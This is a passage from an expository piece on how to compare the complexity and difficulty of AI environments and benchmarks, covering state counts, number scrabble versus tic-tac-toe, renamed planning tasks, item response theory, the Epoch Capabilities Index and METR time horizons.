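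Counting only the pictures that can occur would bring the score back to 44.7 if each position always looked the same. With a real camera, changes in light and sensor noise turn one position into a huge number of pictures, and a more precise camera produces more of them. Counting positions avoids this problem, but it is possible only because the rules of chess define what a position is.

A difference that matters for the task might serve as a unit for both. Doctor and colleagues suggest something similar for CartPole when they recommend bins that separate the states relevant to balancing the pole. But knowing which differences matter requires knowing a good deal about how to succeed at the task.

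A more modest approach is to accept a ranking only if it holds under every reasonable convention. Two-dimensional CartPole scores between 2.2 and 10 under every division into bins that researchers have used, and even with bins ten times finer than those of Doctor and colleagues. Chess scores 44.7 and Go 170.3, so the order of these three meets this test. POGO scores about 16 if only the states reachable from one layout count and about 190 if every conceivable inventory counts, so it could rank below chess or above Go.

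### The same game with numbers

Suppose that researchers agreed on one definition and one set of conventions. Two environments could then have exactly the same score and still differ in difficulty, as number scrabble shows. Two players take turns picking numbers from 1 to 9 without repeating any, and the first to hold three numbers that sum to 15 wins. There are eight such triples, and they are the rows, columns and diagonals of this square:

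| 4 | 9 | 2 |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 5 | 7 |
| 8 | 1 | 6 |

In number scrabble, two players take turns picking numbers from 1 to 9 without reusing any, and the first to hold three that add up to 15 wins. If the numbers are arranged in a 3×3 magic square, picking a number is the same as marking its square in tic-tac-toe. Both games have 5,478 legal positions and 255,168 possible games, and random play succeeds equally often in both. Any measure calculated only from the state graph must give them the same score. But to stop an opponent who holds 2 and 6, a number scrabble player has to work out that the missing number is 7, while a tic-tac-toe player sees two marks in a line.

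Zhang, Johnson and Wang (1998), in *Isomorphic Representations Lead to the Discovery of Different Forms*, tested 90 students on three versions of the game. One used circles in straight lines and another used numbers. In the third, a player needed three large circles that all contained a small circle of the same colour. The computer always moved first and played so that a student could draw only by picking even numbers (the corners of the board) in the first two moves. Students played until they had ten draws in a row.

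Thirty students started with each version. Those with numbers needed significantly more games than those with colours, who needed somewhat more than those with lines. More of the number players also settled on one fixed sequence of moves, without noticing that any even number would do. The even numbers are good because each belongs to three winning triples, while 1, 3, 7 and 9 belong to only two. A player can see this from the lines on a board, but working it out from the numbers takes a lot of mental addition. Zhang had earlier found that people playing with numbers tend to pick large ones such as 9, which loses.

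Each student then played a second version, and knowing the structure did not reliably help. Students learned the colour version faster after playing with numbers, but took longer over the line version after playing with colours. Zhang and colleagues found no sign in the students' moves that they had carried over the structure, so they attribute both effects to habits the students had picked up.

The difficulty of number scrabble also depends on whether the player recognises it as tic-tac-toe. Brancaccio and Stefanutti (2026), in *An application of procedural knowledge space theory*, gave 148 students problems from the game, with the numbers laid out in the square. About half the students knew a similar game, and all of them named tic-tac-toe. According to the fitted models, this group could solve more of the problems than the others. The students were not assigned to the groups at random,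 so the difference could also reflect general ability.

### Renamed planning tasks

Language models show the same effect when researchers change only the names in a planning task. Such a task, for example stacking blocks in a given order, specifies objects, a starting state, a goal and the available actions. Replacing "stack" and "block" with random strings leaves the state graph and every valid plan unchanged.

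Corrêa, Pereira and Seipp (2025), in *Frontier Large Language Models Rival State-of-the-Art Planners*, did this with 360 tasks from eight domains. Conventional planning programs ignore the meaning of names, so their results were the same. The language models solved fewer tasks:

| Model | Solved with normal names | Solved with random names | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 157 | 93 | 41% |
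| GPT-5 | 205 | 152 | 26% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 233 | 203 | 13% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 245 | 231 | 6% |

The table also supports the best defence of structural measures, which is that structure might predict difficulty well for sufficiently capable agents, since the names mattered less for better models. Gemini 3.1 Pro often recognised four of the domains despite the random names, but this does not seem to explain why the names affected it less, because it lost seven tasks in those four domains and seven in the four it never recognised. Random names still affected even this model, which used many more reasoning tokens on the renamed tasks.

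One structural measure can also predict another very well. *When Planning Problems Become Hard for LLMs* (Debnath, Adedigba and Mallipeddi, 2026) defines structural difficulty as the length of the shortest plan. It estimates this length without solving the task by assuming that no action ever makes a true fact false, an old technique from planning research. In three domains, the rank correlation between this estimate and the length of the shortest plan averaged 0.93, compared with 0.66 for the number of objects. The tasks were small, with shortest plans of at most 12 steps.

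Debnath and colleagues renamed progressively more terms in a block-stacking domain. The share of a language model's plans that were valid fell from 67.5% with the normal names to 40.0% with every term renamed, although the shortest plans were the same throughout. They also found that calibration on the model's own results mattered more than the choice of structural score for deciding which tasks to give to a language model and which to a conventional planner.

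### Merging equivalent states

Measures of structure would track difficulty more closely if they counted states that call for the same behaviour as one state. This would remove the padding that inflates many scores. In the hypothetical corridor with 190 flickering lamps, for example, ignoring the lamps reduces 10<sup>60</sup> states to 501.

Brancaccio and Stefanutti merged the states of tic-tac-toe step by step to model how people think about the game:

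| What counts as one state | States | Base-10 logarithm |
|---|---|---|
| A legal position | 5,478 | 3.74 |
| The same, ignoring rotations and reflections | 765 | 2.88 |
| The same, keeping only positions relevant to a win under best play | 614 | 2.79 |
| All positions that lead to a win by the same sequences of tactics | 47 | 1.67 |
| The same, ignoring the loser's choice of last move | 21 | 1.32 |

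They described every move as one of eight tactics, such as "block" or "fork" (creating two threats at once). They treated two positions as the same if exactly the same sequences of tactics led from each to a win.

The method has three drawbacks. The most serious for large games is that it requires working out the best moves before merging any positions, which is easy in tic-tac-toe but impossible in chess. In Nim with sixty piles of up to 999 matches, the positions fall into only 1,024 classes if those with the same pattern of odd and even binary columns count as one, but nobody could have merged them that way before discovering the winning rule.

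The result also depends on the goal and on the tactics used to describe the game. Brancaccio and Stefanutti counted draws as failures and took their tactics from earlier studies of human players. A different list of tactics would change the count. The count is also no longer intrinsic to the game, because the right amount of merging depended on who was playing. A model built from the 21-state version was a better fit for students who had recognised tic-tac-toe, while one built from the 47-state version was a better fit for the rest.

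Merging also fails to separate number scrabble from tic-tac-toe, though it should. The two games have the same state graph, so any merging based on the rules leaves them with the same number of states. To score number scrabble higher, a measure would have to include the work of adding numbers, which is trivial for a calculator but slow for a person.

### Three scores and no overall order

Even perfect scores for size, rarity of success and diversity would not add up to a ranking by themselves. Here are two imaginary environments with scores from 0 to 1, where higher means more complex:

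| | Size | Rarity of success | Diversity |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.9 | 0.4 | 0.2 |
| B | 0.3 | 0.5 | 0.6 |

If the three measures are weighted equally, A is more complex, with a score of 0.50 to B's 0.47. If diversity gets half the weight and the other two measures get a quarter each, B is more complex, with a score of 0.50 to A's 0.43. The order stays the same under all weightings only if one environment scores at least as high as the other on every measure.

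Real scores conflict in the same way. CartPole has the same number of states and the same game tree whether gravity is normal or raised. With raised gravity, the published share of successful sequences is slightly lower, which counts as more complex. The entropy is also lower, which counts as less complex if higher entropy is taken to mean more complexity. Which version ranks as more complex overall therefore depends on how the measures are weighted, even though the trained agents' performance fell by about half with raised gravity.

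Rescaling the scores doesn't remove this problem, because it doesn't change the type of scale they are on. On an ordinal scale, only the order is meaningful. For example, finishing places in a race give the order of the runners but not the gaps between them. On a ratio scale, zero means none of the quantity and ratios are meaningful, so ten kilometres is twice as far as five. The number of states is on a ratio scale as a count, but as a measure of complexity it is ordinal at best, since nobody has shown that twice as many states make an environment twice as complex.

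Taking logarithms keeps the order of environments on each measure but can change the order of their totals. If one environment has 10 kinds of object and 1,000 states, and another has 100 kinds and 200 states, the first has the higher total when the counts are added (1,010 to 300), but the second does when their base-10 logarithms are added (4.3 to 4). The base also matters if the total includes scores that are not logarithms, such as normalised entropy. Using base 2 instead of base 10 multiplies the size scores by 3.32, which more than triples their weight relative to those other scores. A logarithm of 60 for POGO and 6 for CartPole also doesn't mean that POGO is ten times as complex.

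Ranks remove the units, but they discard the distances between scores and depend on which other environments are in the list. If environment C beats environment D on size and D beats C on diversity, their ranks add up to a tie. Adding a third environment can break the tie even though C and D haven't changed. C comes out ahead if the third environment falls between them on size and above both on diversity, while D comes out ahead if it falls between them on diversity and below both on size.

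Normalising scores to a range from 0 to 1 has the same weakness. The state scores in the framework run from 3 for tic-tac-toe to 80 for Monopoly, so a difference of 18 points becomes 0.23. Adding Go, with a score of 170, shrinks the same difference to 0.11. Suppose one environment scores 18 points higher than another on size but 0.15 lower on diversity. If size and diversity are weighted equally, adding Go changes it from the more complex of the two to the less complex.

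Multiplying scores instead of adding them solves the problem of units if both scores are on ratio scales. Counting objects in dozens instead of singly, for example, divides every product by 12 and doesn't change their order. But someone still has to decide whether to square one of the factors, which amounts to choosing weights.

The most promising answer is to choose the weights to suit a purpose. For example, if the aim is to predict how much reward an agent loses while learning, one can fit the weights to results. This has not yet produced weights that work everywhere. Conserva and colleagues found that the useful predictors differed between their four classes of environment.

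### What Doctor and colleagues claim

Doctor and colleagues do not claim to have found a universal scale, and some of these objections would be unfair if they assumed such a claim. They call their values estimates rather than measurements, and they expect that no single measure will fit all cases and that researchers will choose the most suitable one for each context. In the workshop version, they already described generalising such estimates across diverse domains as challenging. They also regard the room for expert judgment as an advantage. Someone who knows Monopoly, for example, can decide which parts of the game are worth counting.

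They nevertheless hold that deriving values systematically allows "a robust and rich set of comparisons". For example, they say that MNIST has very low entropy and CIFAR-10 very high entropy. This is one of the better-matched pairs in the table, because both numbers describe pixel brightness, but most of the gap still comes from the normalisation. Letting experts use their judgment makes each score more sensible within its own domain, but it also means that experts on different domains will count different things.

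### Comparisons that hold

The safest comparisons are between versions of one environment, scored with the same formula and assumptions. In three-dimensional CartPole, for example, each additional ball raises the state score. The choice of bins affects the size of the increase, but a game with three balls always has more states than one with two, as long as both use the same bins.

The two CartPole games can also be compared with each other. The three-dimensional one has more states, a larger game tree, a higher total entropy and a lower estimated share of successful sequences. It therefore ranks as more complex however these four scores are weighted, although the estimated share of successful sequences rests on an uncertain model of how the pole falls. The sizes of tic-tac-toe and Qubic can be compared because the same formula applies to both boards.

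Thórisson and colleagues recommend building families of tasks for this purpose. They object that most current tests produce a single score that is "incomparable to performance on other tasks", and want designers to be able to vary an environment along known dimensions with predictable effects. In their example, an agent has to reach a goal on a plane. A designer can make the goal move back and forth, delay the agent's observations by one time step, or reveal the goal only at every other step. The designer can then tell which version has the longer delay or the less visible goal without a general formula for complexity. Thórisson and colleagues warn that a small change in the code can sometimes have a large effect on the task.

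Comparisons of this kind also fit the problem Doctor and colleagues started from, moving a system from a simulator to the real world. The underwater robot has the same sensors and tasks in the simulator and the open sea. Doctor and colleagues describe the sea as larger and more diverse in those terms, and a developer could check this by counting how many different readings correspond to one state in each environment.

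A programme on novelty also needs same-environment comparisons first. Researchers can compare CartPole under raised gravity with ordinary CartPole, and Monopoly under a changed rule with ordinary Monopoly. But an extra ball that multiplied the number of CartPole states by a billion would not necessarily be a harsher change than a new rule that multiplied the number of Monopoly positions by a thousand.

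## Common scales built from human and model performance

Researchers can compare an extra ball in CartPole with a changed rule in Monopoly without counting states. They can test the same agents on both changes and see which one lowers their success rate more. This measures difficulty, so the result depends on which agents are tested, but it puts two very different environments on one scale.

### Linking tests through shared test takers

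Schools face the same problem when students sit different exams. Item response theory, which comes from educational testing, gives the probability *P* that a test taker succeeds as

P = 1 / (1 + exp(−a(ability − difficulty)))

If ability equals difficulty, *P* is 0.5. The slope *a* determines how quickly *P* changes around that point. With a slope of 1, a test taker whose ability is one point above the difficulty succeeds 73% of the time, and a test taker one point below it succeeds 27%. For a test with many questions, *P* can also stand for the expected score.

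Suppose three models have taken two tests, both with a slope of 1:

| | Board-game test | Photograph test |
|---|---|---|
| Model A | 73% | not taken |
| Model B | 50% | 27% |
| Model C | not taken | 50% |

If we set the difficulty of the board-game test to 0, A has an ability of 1 and B has an ability of 0. B scored 27% on the photograph test, which puts that test's difficulty one point above B's ability, at 1. C scored 50% on the same test, so C's ability is also 1. A and C therefore have the same ability on this scale, although they took no test in common and C's only score is lower than A's.

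The link between the tests depends entirely on B. Suppose a fourth model takes both tests and scores 50% on each. Its results would put the difficulty of the photograph test at 0 instead of 1, which would lower C's ability from 1 to 0. The formula assumes that each test taker has a single ability that applies to both tests, so either B or the fourth model, or both, must be an exception or have been lucky. A fit to all the scores would give a difficulty of about 0.5, which matches neither model's results.

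The numbers also have no natural zero or unit. Adding 10 to every ability and difficulty leaves the predictions unchanged, and so does doubling them all and halving the slopes. So someone has to fix two points on the scale, as with the freezing and boiling points of water on a thermometer.

DARPA planned to test each agent in more than one environment, though not necessarily in all of them, which would have provided the overlap this method requires. But an agent that its developers rebuild for each environment is arguably not the same test taker. Language models are more convenient because the same model can attempt chess puzzles, mathematics and programming unchanged.

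### The Epoch Capabilities Index

Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, uses this formula to combine scores from many tests (benchmarks) into the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) introduced the approach, and the index covers 41 benchmarks, according to Epoch AI's *Overview*. A statistical fit estimates every model's capability and every benchmark's difficulty and slope together, from the scores alone. According to Epoch AI's *Methodology*, a model needs at least four scores between 10% and 90% to be included. Epoch AI sets the scale by fixing Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150.

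Benchmarks receive a difficulty on the same scale, but that number does not fully determine which of two benchmarks is harder. WeirdML, which tests machine learning on unusual data, and ARC-AGI, a set of puzzles about coloured grids, both have a difficulty of 145.4. Their slopes are 0.08 and 0.21, which leads to these expected scores:

| Model's ECI | WeirdML | ARC-AGI |
|---|---|---|
| 140 | 39% | 25% |
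| 145 | 49% | 48% |
| 150 | 59% | 72% |

ARC-AGI is the harder of the two benchmarks for a model at 140 on the scale, but the easier one for a model at 150. Two benchmarks have the same order of difficulty for every model only if their slopes are equal.

Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, report that Claude Fable 5.2 set a record ECI of 174 in November 2026, ahead of GPT-6 Astra at 169. Epoch AI points out that an ECI value means nothing in isolation, but differences between values are meaningful. In theory, a rise from 100 to 110 is as large an improvement as one from 140 to 150. A count of states doesn't provide equal steps like these, but the ECI's equal steps come from its formula. Another curve that fitted the scores about as well could space the same models differently.

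Scores also change after a model's release, because each new result goes into a joint fit. GPT-5.2 scored 153.3 in the data that Epoch AI used in September 2026. Epoch AI's *GPT-5.2*, a page from late November, gives it 155. The page puts the best of 242 models at 173, one point below the record announced earlier that month. Between September and late November, Epoch changed its statistical method, which shifted the scores of models stronger than GPT-4 by about one point on average.

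The new method also estimates the probability that one model is more capable than another, which Bogaart and colleagues put at 99% for GPT-6 Astra over Claude Fable 5.1. That figure covers uncertainty within the statistical model but not the possibility that a single ability is the wrong description. Lee separates the benchmarks by domain in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*. At that point, Astra had a general ECI of 166 and Fable 5.1 had 164. Astra scored a record 170 on mathematics, but on software engineering it scored 164 to Fable 5.1's 167. If these two models were used to link a mathematics test to a programming test, their results would give different answers about which test was harder, as in the example with board games and photographs.

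In *Domain-specific ECI*, Epoch AI stretches each domain's scale so that scores rise at the same overall pace as the general index, so the scores cannot show whether AI is improving faster in mathematics or in programming. They can show that a model is unusually strong in one domain, or that it has made a sudden jump there.

Statisticians can replace the single ability with several and give each test its own mix of them. This better describes models with uneven abilities, but the tests no longer have a fixed order of difficulty. For some models, a test that needs mostly mathematics is harder than one that needs mostly programming, while for others it is easier.

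Epoch lists further limits. Developers can train models to do well on particular benchmarks, which inflates their scores. A highly specialised model can have a low ECI despite being very capable in its field, and a high ECI does not guarantee success on tasks outside the 41 benchmarks. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) tested six models on real tasks from Epoch's work. None of them, including the two at the top of the index, met the standard Epoch sets for its employees.

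### Human working time

METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, measures a task's difficulty by how long it takes human professionals. It defines a model's 50% time horizon as the human time needed for tasks that the model completes on its own half the time. METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) describes the original tasks as three sets of software and research problems that take people between one second and 16 hours. Each model attempts each task about eight times, according to Epoch AI's *METR Time Horizons*.

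The calculation resembles item response theory, except that the difficulty of each task is known in advance. It is the logarithm of the human time:

P = 1 / (1 + exp(−a(log<sub>2</sub> horizon − log<sub>2</sub> human time)))

Suppose a model has a horizon of one hour and a slope of 0.6. A 15-minute task is two halvings shorter than the horizon, so the model succeeds at it 77% of the time. It succeeds at a four-hour task 23% of the time. If the horizon were defined by an 80% success rate instead of 50%, it would be only 12 minutes.

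METR found that the horizon of the best models had doubled about every seven months since 2019, and possibly every four months in 2024. In January 2026, METR (2026) re-estimated the horizons of the more recent models on a revised set of tasks. The new estimates, combined with the old ones for the earliest models, gave the same doubling time as before, 196 days.

A minute is a more concrete unit than a point of ECI, and it exists in every domain. If human time were a good measure of difficulty for AI, a model would have about the same horizon in every domain. METR tested this in 2025 by calculating horizons from existing benchmarks in other fields. In preliminary results, horizons were roughly similar for software, scientific questions, mathematics contests, video understanding and self-driving cars. But they were about 100 times shorter for OSWorld, a benchmark in which a model operates an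 ordinary computer through its screen. The software horizon was about an hour and a half at the time, so the horizon for computer use was about a minute of human time.

Epoch AI reports that people took a median of about 112 seconds per task on OSWorld and scored about 73%, while the best systems of the time scored a little over 40%. Since the systems failed more than half of the tasks, their horizon was probably below two minutes. Human time can also overstate how hard a task is for models, which can quickly find a fact in a text that would take most people days to read.

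METR's later *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* reports that horizons in other domains have also grown exponentially, but from different levels. METR expects horizons to differ by several orders of magnitude across all economically valuable tasks. An hour of programming and an hour of clicking through menus can therefore differ greatly in difficulty for a model, even though both take a person the same time.

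The environments in the earlier sections show other problems with human time. In CartPole, each tick lasts 0.02 seconds, so keeping the pole up for 200 ticks takes four seconds. A player's skill and the strength of gravity affect how often people succeed, but not how long success takes. For MNIST, the score depends on what counts as one task. If reading a digit takes a second, labelling one image takes a second, but labelling all 10,000 test images takes almost three hours. The longer task is no harder per image, although it offers more chances to make a mistake. Viewing time, the measure of image difficulty used by Mayo and colleagues, avoids this problem by fixing the task at one image.

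A task's measured length also depends on who does the work. METR warns that its times correspond to people with little background knowledge of the project, such as a new employee or an outside contractor. A programmer who had maintained the same software for years might finish much faster, so the same task would be rated as shorter.

Long tasks are expensive to time, so there are few of them. *How to game the METR plot* objects that only 14 of the original tasks took people between one and four hours, although the best models of 2025 had horizons in that range. If a model solves about half of 14 tasks, the standard error of its success rate is √(0.25/14), or about 13 percentage points. With a slope of 0.6, an error of that size near the middle of the curve changes the horizon by a factor of about 1.9. The full estimate is less uncertain because it also uses shorter and longer tasks. Even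 so, a developer could noticeably raise a model's horizon by training it on just a few kinds of task.

### Grading what a task demands

A third approach grades each question against written rubrics. *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power* (Zhou et al., 2025) presents 18 rubrics, each describing increasing levels of one kind of demand, such as reasoning, knowledge of a field or metacognition (monitoring one's own thinking). A language model applies the rubrics, giving each question 18 grades instead of one difficulty score. The study graded the questions in 63 tasks this way and tested 15 language models on them. The results give each model a profile of abilities on the same scales as the demands.

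A second program can then use the grades to predict whether a model will answer a new question correctly. Zhou and colleagues compared this program with two predictors that did not use the grades. One used embeddings, which are lists of numbers that represent a text, and the other was a language model fine-tuned to make the predictions. The program that used the grades made better predictions than either, especially for tasks and benchmarks that were not part of its training. Predicting well on new benchmarks matters for comparisons across domains, because a scale that works only for familiar benchmarks cannot be used to place a new one.

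Grades can distinguish tasks that structural scores cannot. Number scrabble and tic-tac-toe have identical state graphs, but a grader can see that only number scrabble requires adding numbers. Grades also stay the same when better models appear, unlike the best model's success rate.

The comparison relies on graders recognising what a task demands. Nim with sixty piles appears to need an enormous search, so a grader who does not know the binary rule would probably give it a high grade for reasoning. A grader who sees only the question would also give CIFAR-10 the same grades whether its labels were correct or shuffled, because a photograph of a frog demands the same knowledge of animals whether its official label is "frog" or "truck". Yet the shuffled version is impossible to learn. A language model used as a grader may also share blind spots with the models it is meant to help predict.

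The 18 grades, like separate scores for size, sparsity and diversity, do not give an overall order by themselves. A predictor can combine them into one probability of success, but that probability is specific to one model.

### Environments for language-model agents

Many environments for current AI systems are websites, code repositories or simulated offices where a language model uses software tools. Li, Jin and colleagues (2026) survey how researchers build and evaluate these environments in *Agentic Environment Engineering for Large Language Models*. They divide an environment's quality into correctness, diversity, complexity and fidelity, and find that only correctness has well-established evaluation methods.

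The older counts are of little use here because most actions are pieces of text. If a model chooses from 100,000 tokens (words or parts of words) and writes a reply of 1,000 tokens, there are 10<sup>5,000</sup> possible replies. A single reply would score 5,000, about six times the game-tree score of the whole POGO task, even if the question were simple arithmetic.

Builders therefore tend to describe complexity by how many steps a solution takes, how many tools are available, how many calls the agent has to make to other programs (API calls), or how often people and strong models succeed.

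Step count is an imperfect measure of difficulty because some steps are riskier than others. One difficult decision can matter more than 20 routine clicks. Agents can also often correct mistakes, for example by reading an error message and trying again, which weakens the link between step count and failure. Without corrections, an agent that gets each step right 95% of the time would complete 5 steps in 77% of attempts and 20 steps in 36%.

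The number of steps also depends on how the builder divided up the tools. An agent booking a flight needs at least four calls if there are separate tools for searching, choosing a seat, entering passenger details and paying, but only one if a single tool does everything. It must work out the same dates and names either way. The number of tools is just as easy to change. Adding fifty irrelevant tools would not change the shortest solution, and how much they distracted a model would depend on the model.

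Success rates avoid these problems because they come from the finished task. People scored about 73% on OSWorld, for example, so even short computer tasks were not trivial for them. But a success rate depends on who or what was tested. On a hypothetical benchmark with an ECI difficulty of 150 and the slope of ARC-AGI, GPT-5, from August 2025, would score 50%, and a model with an ECI score of 174, the record of November 2026, would score over 99%. The benchmark would have gone from hard to nearly solved in 15 months without any change to its tasks.

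Item response theory is supposed to separate a benchmark's difficulty from the models' ability, so a benchmark rated 150 should stay at 150 as models improve. This works only if models improve evenly across tasks. If developers start training on office software, later models will do better on office tasks than their general ability predicts. A fit that includes those models will lower the estimated difficulty of office tasks relative to other tasks. An environment's place on the scale can therefore change because of what developers chose to train on.

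Li and colleagues describe methods that some builders use to adjust the difficulty of tasks as an agent improves, so that the agent always has something to learn. If a builder tunes a web-shopping environment and a programming environment until the same agent succeeds half the time in each, the two are equally difficult for that agent but may not be for others, as WeirdML and ARC-AGI show.

Selecting tasks that a strong model fails can make them look harder than they are, even for that model. Suppose the model has a 50% chance of solving each of 1,000 tasks on any attempt, and the builder keeps the roughly 500 it fails on the first attempt. Its recorded success rate on those tasks is zero, but it would solve about half of them on a second attempt.
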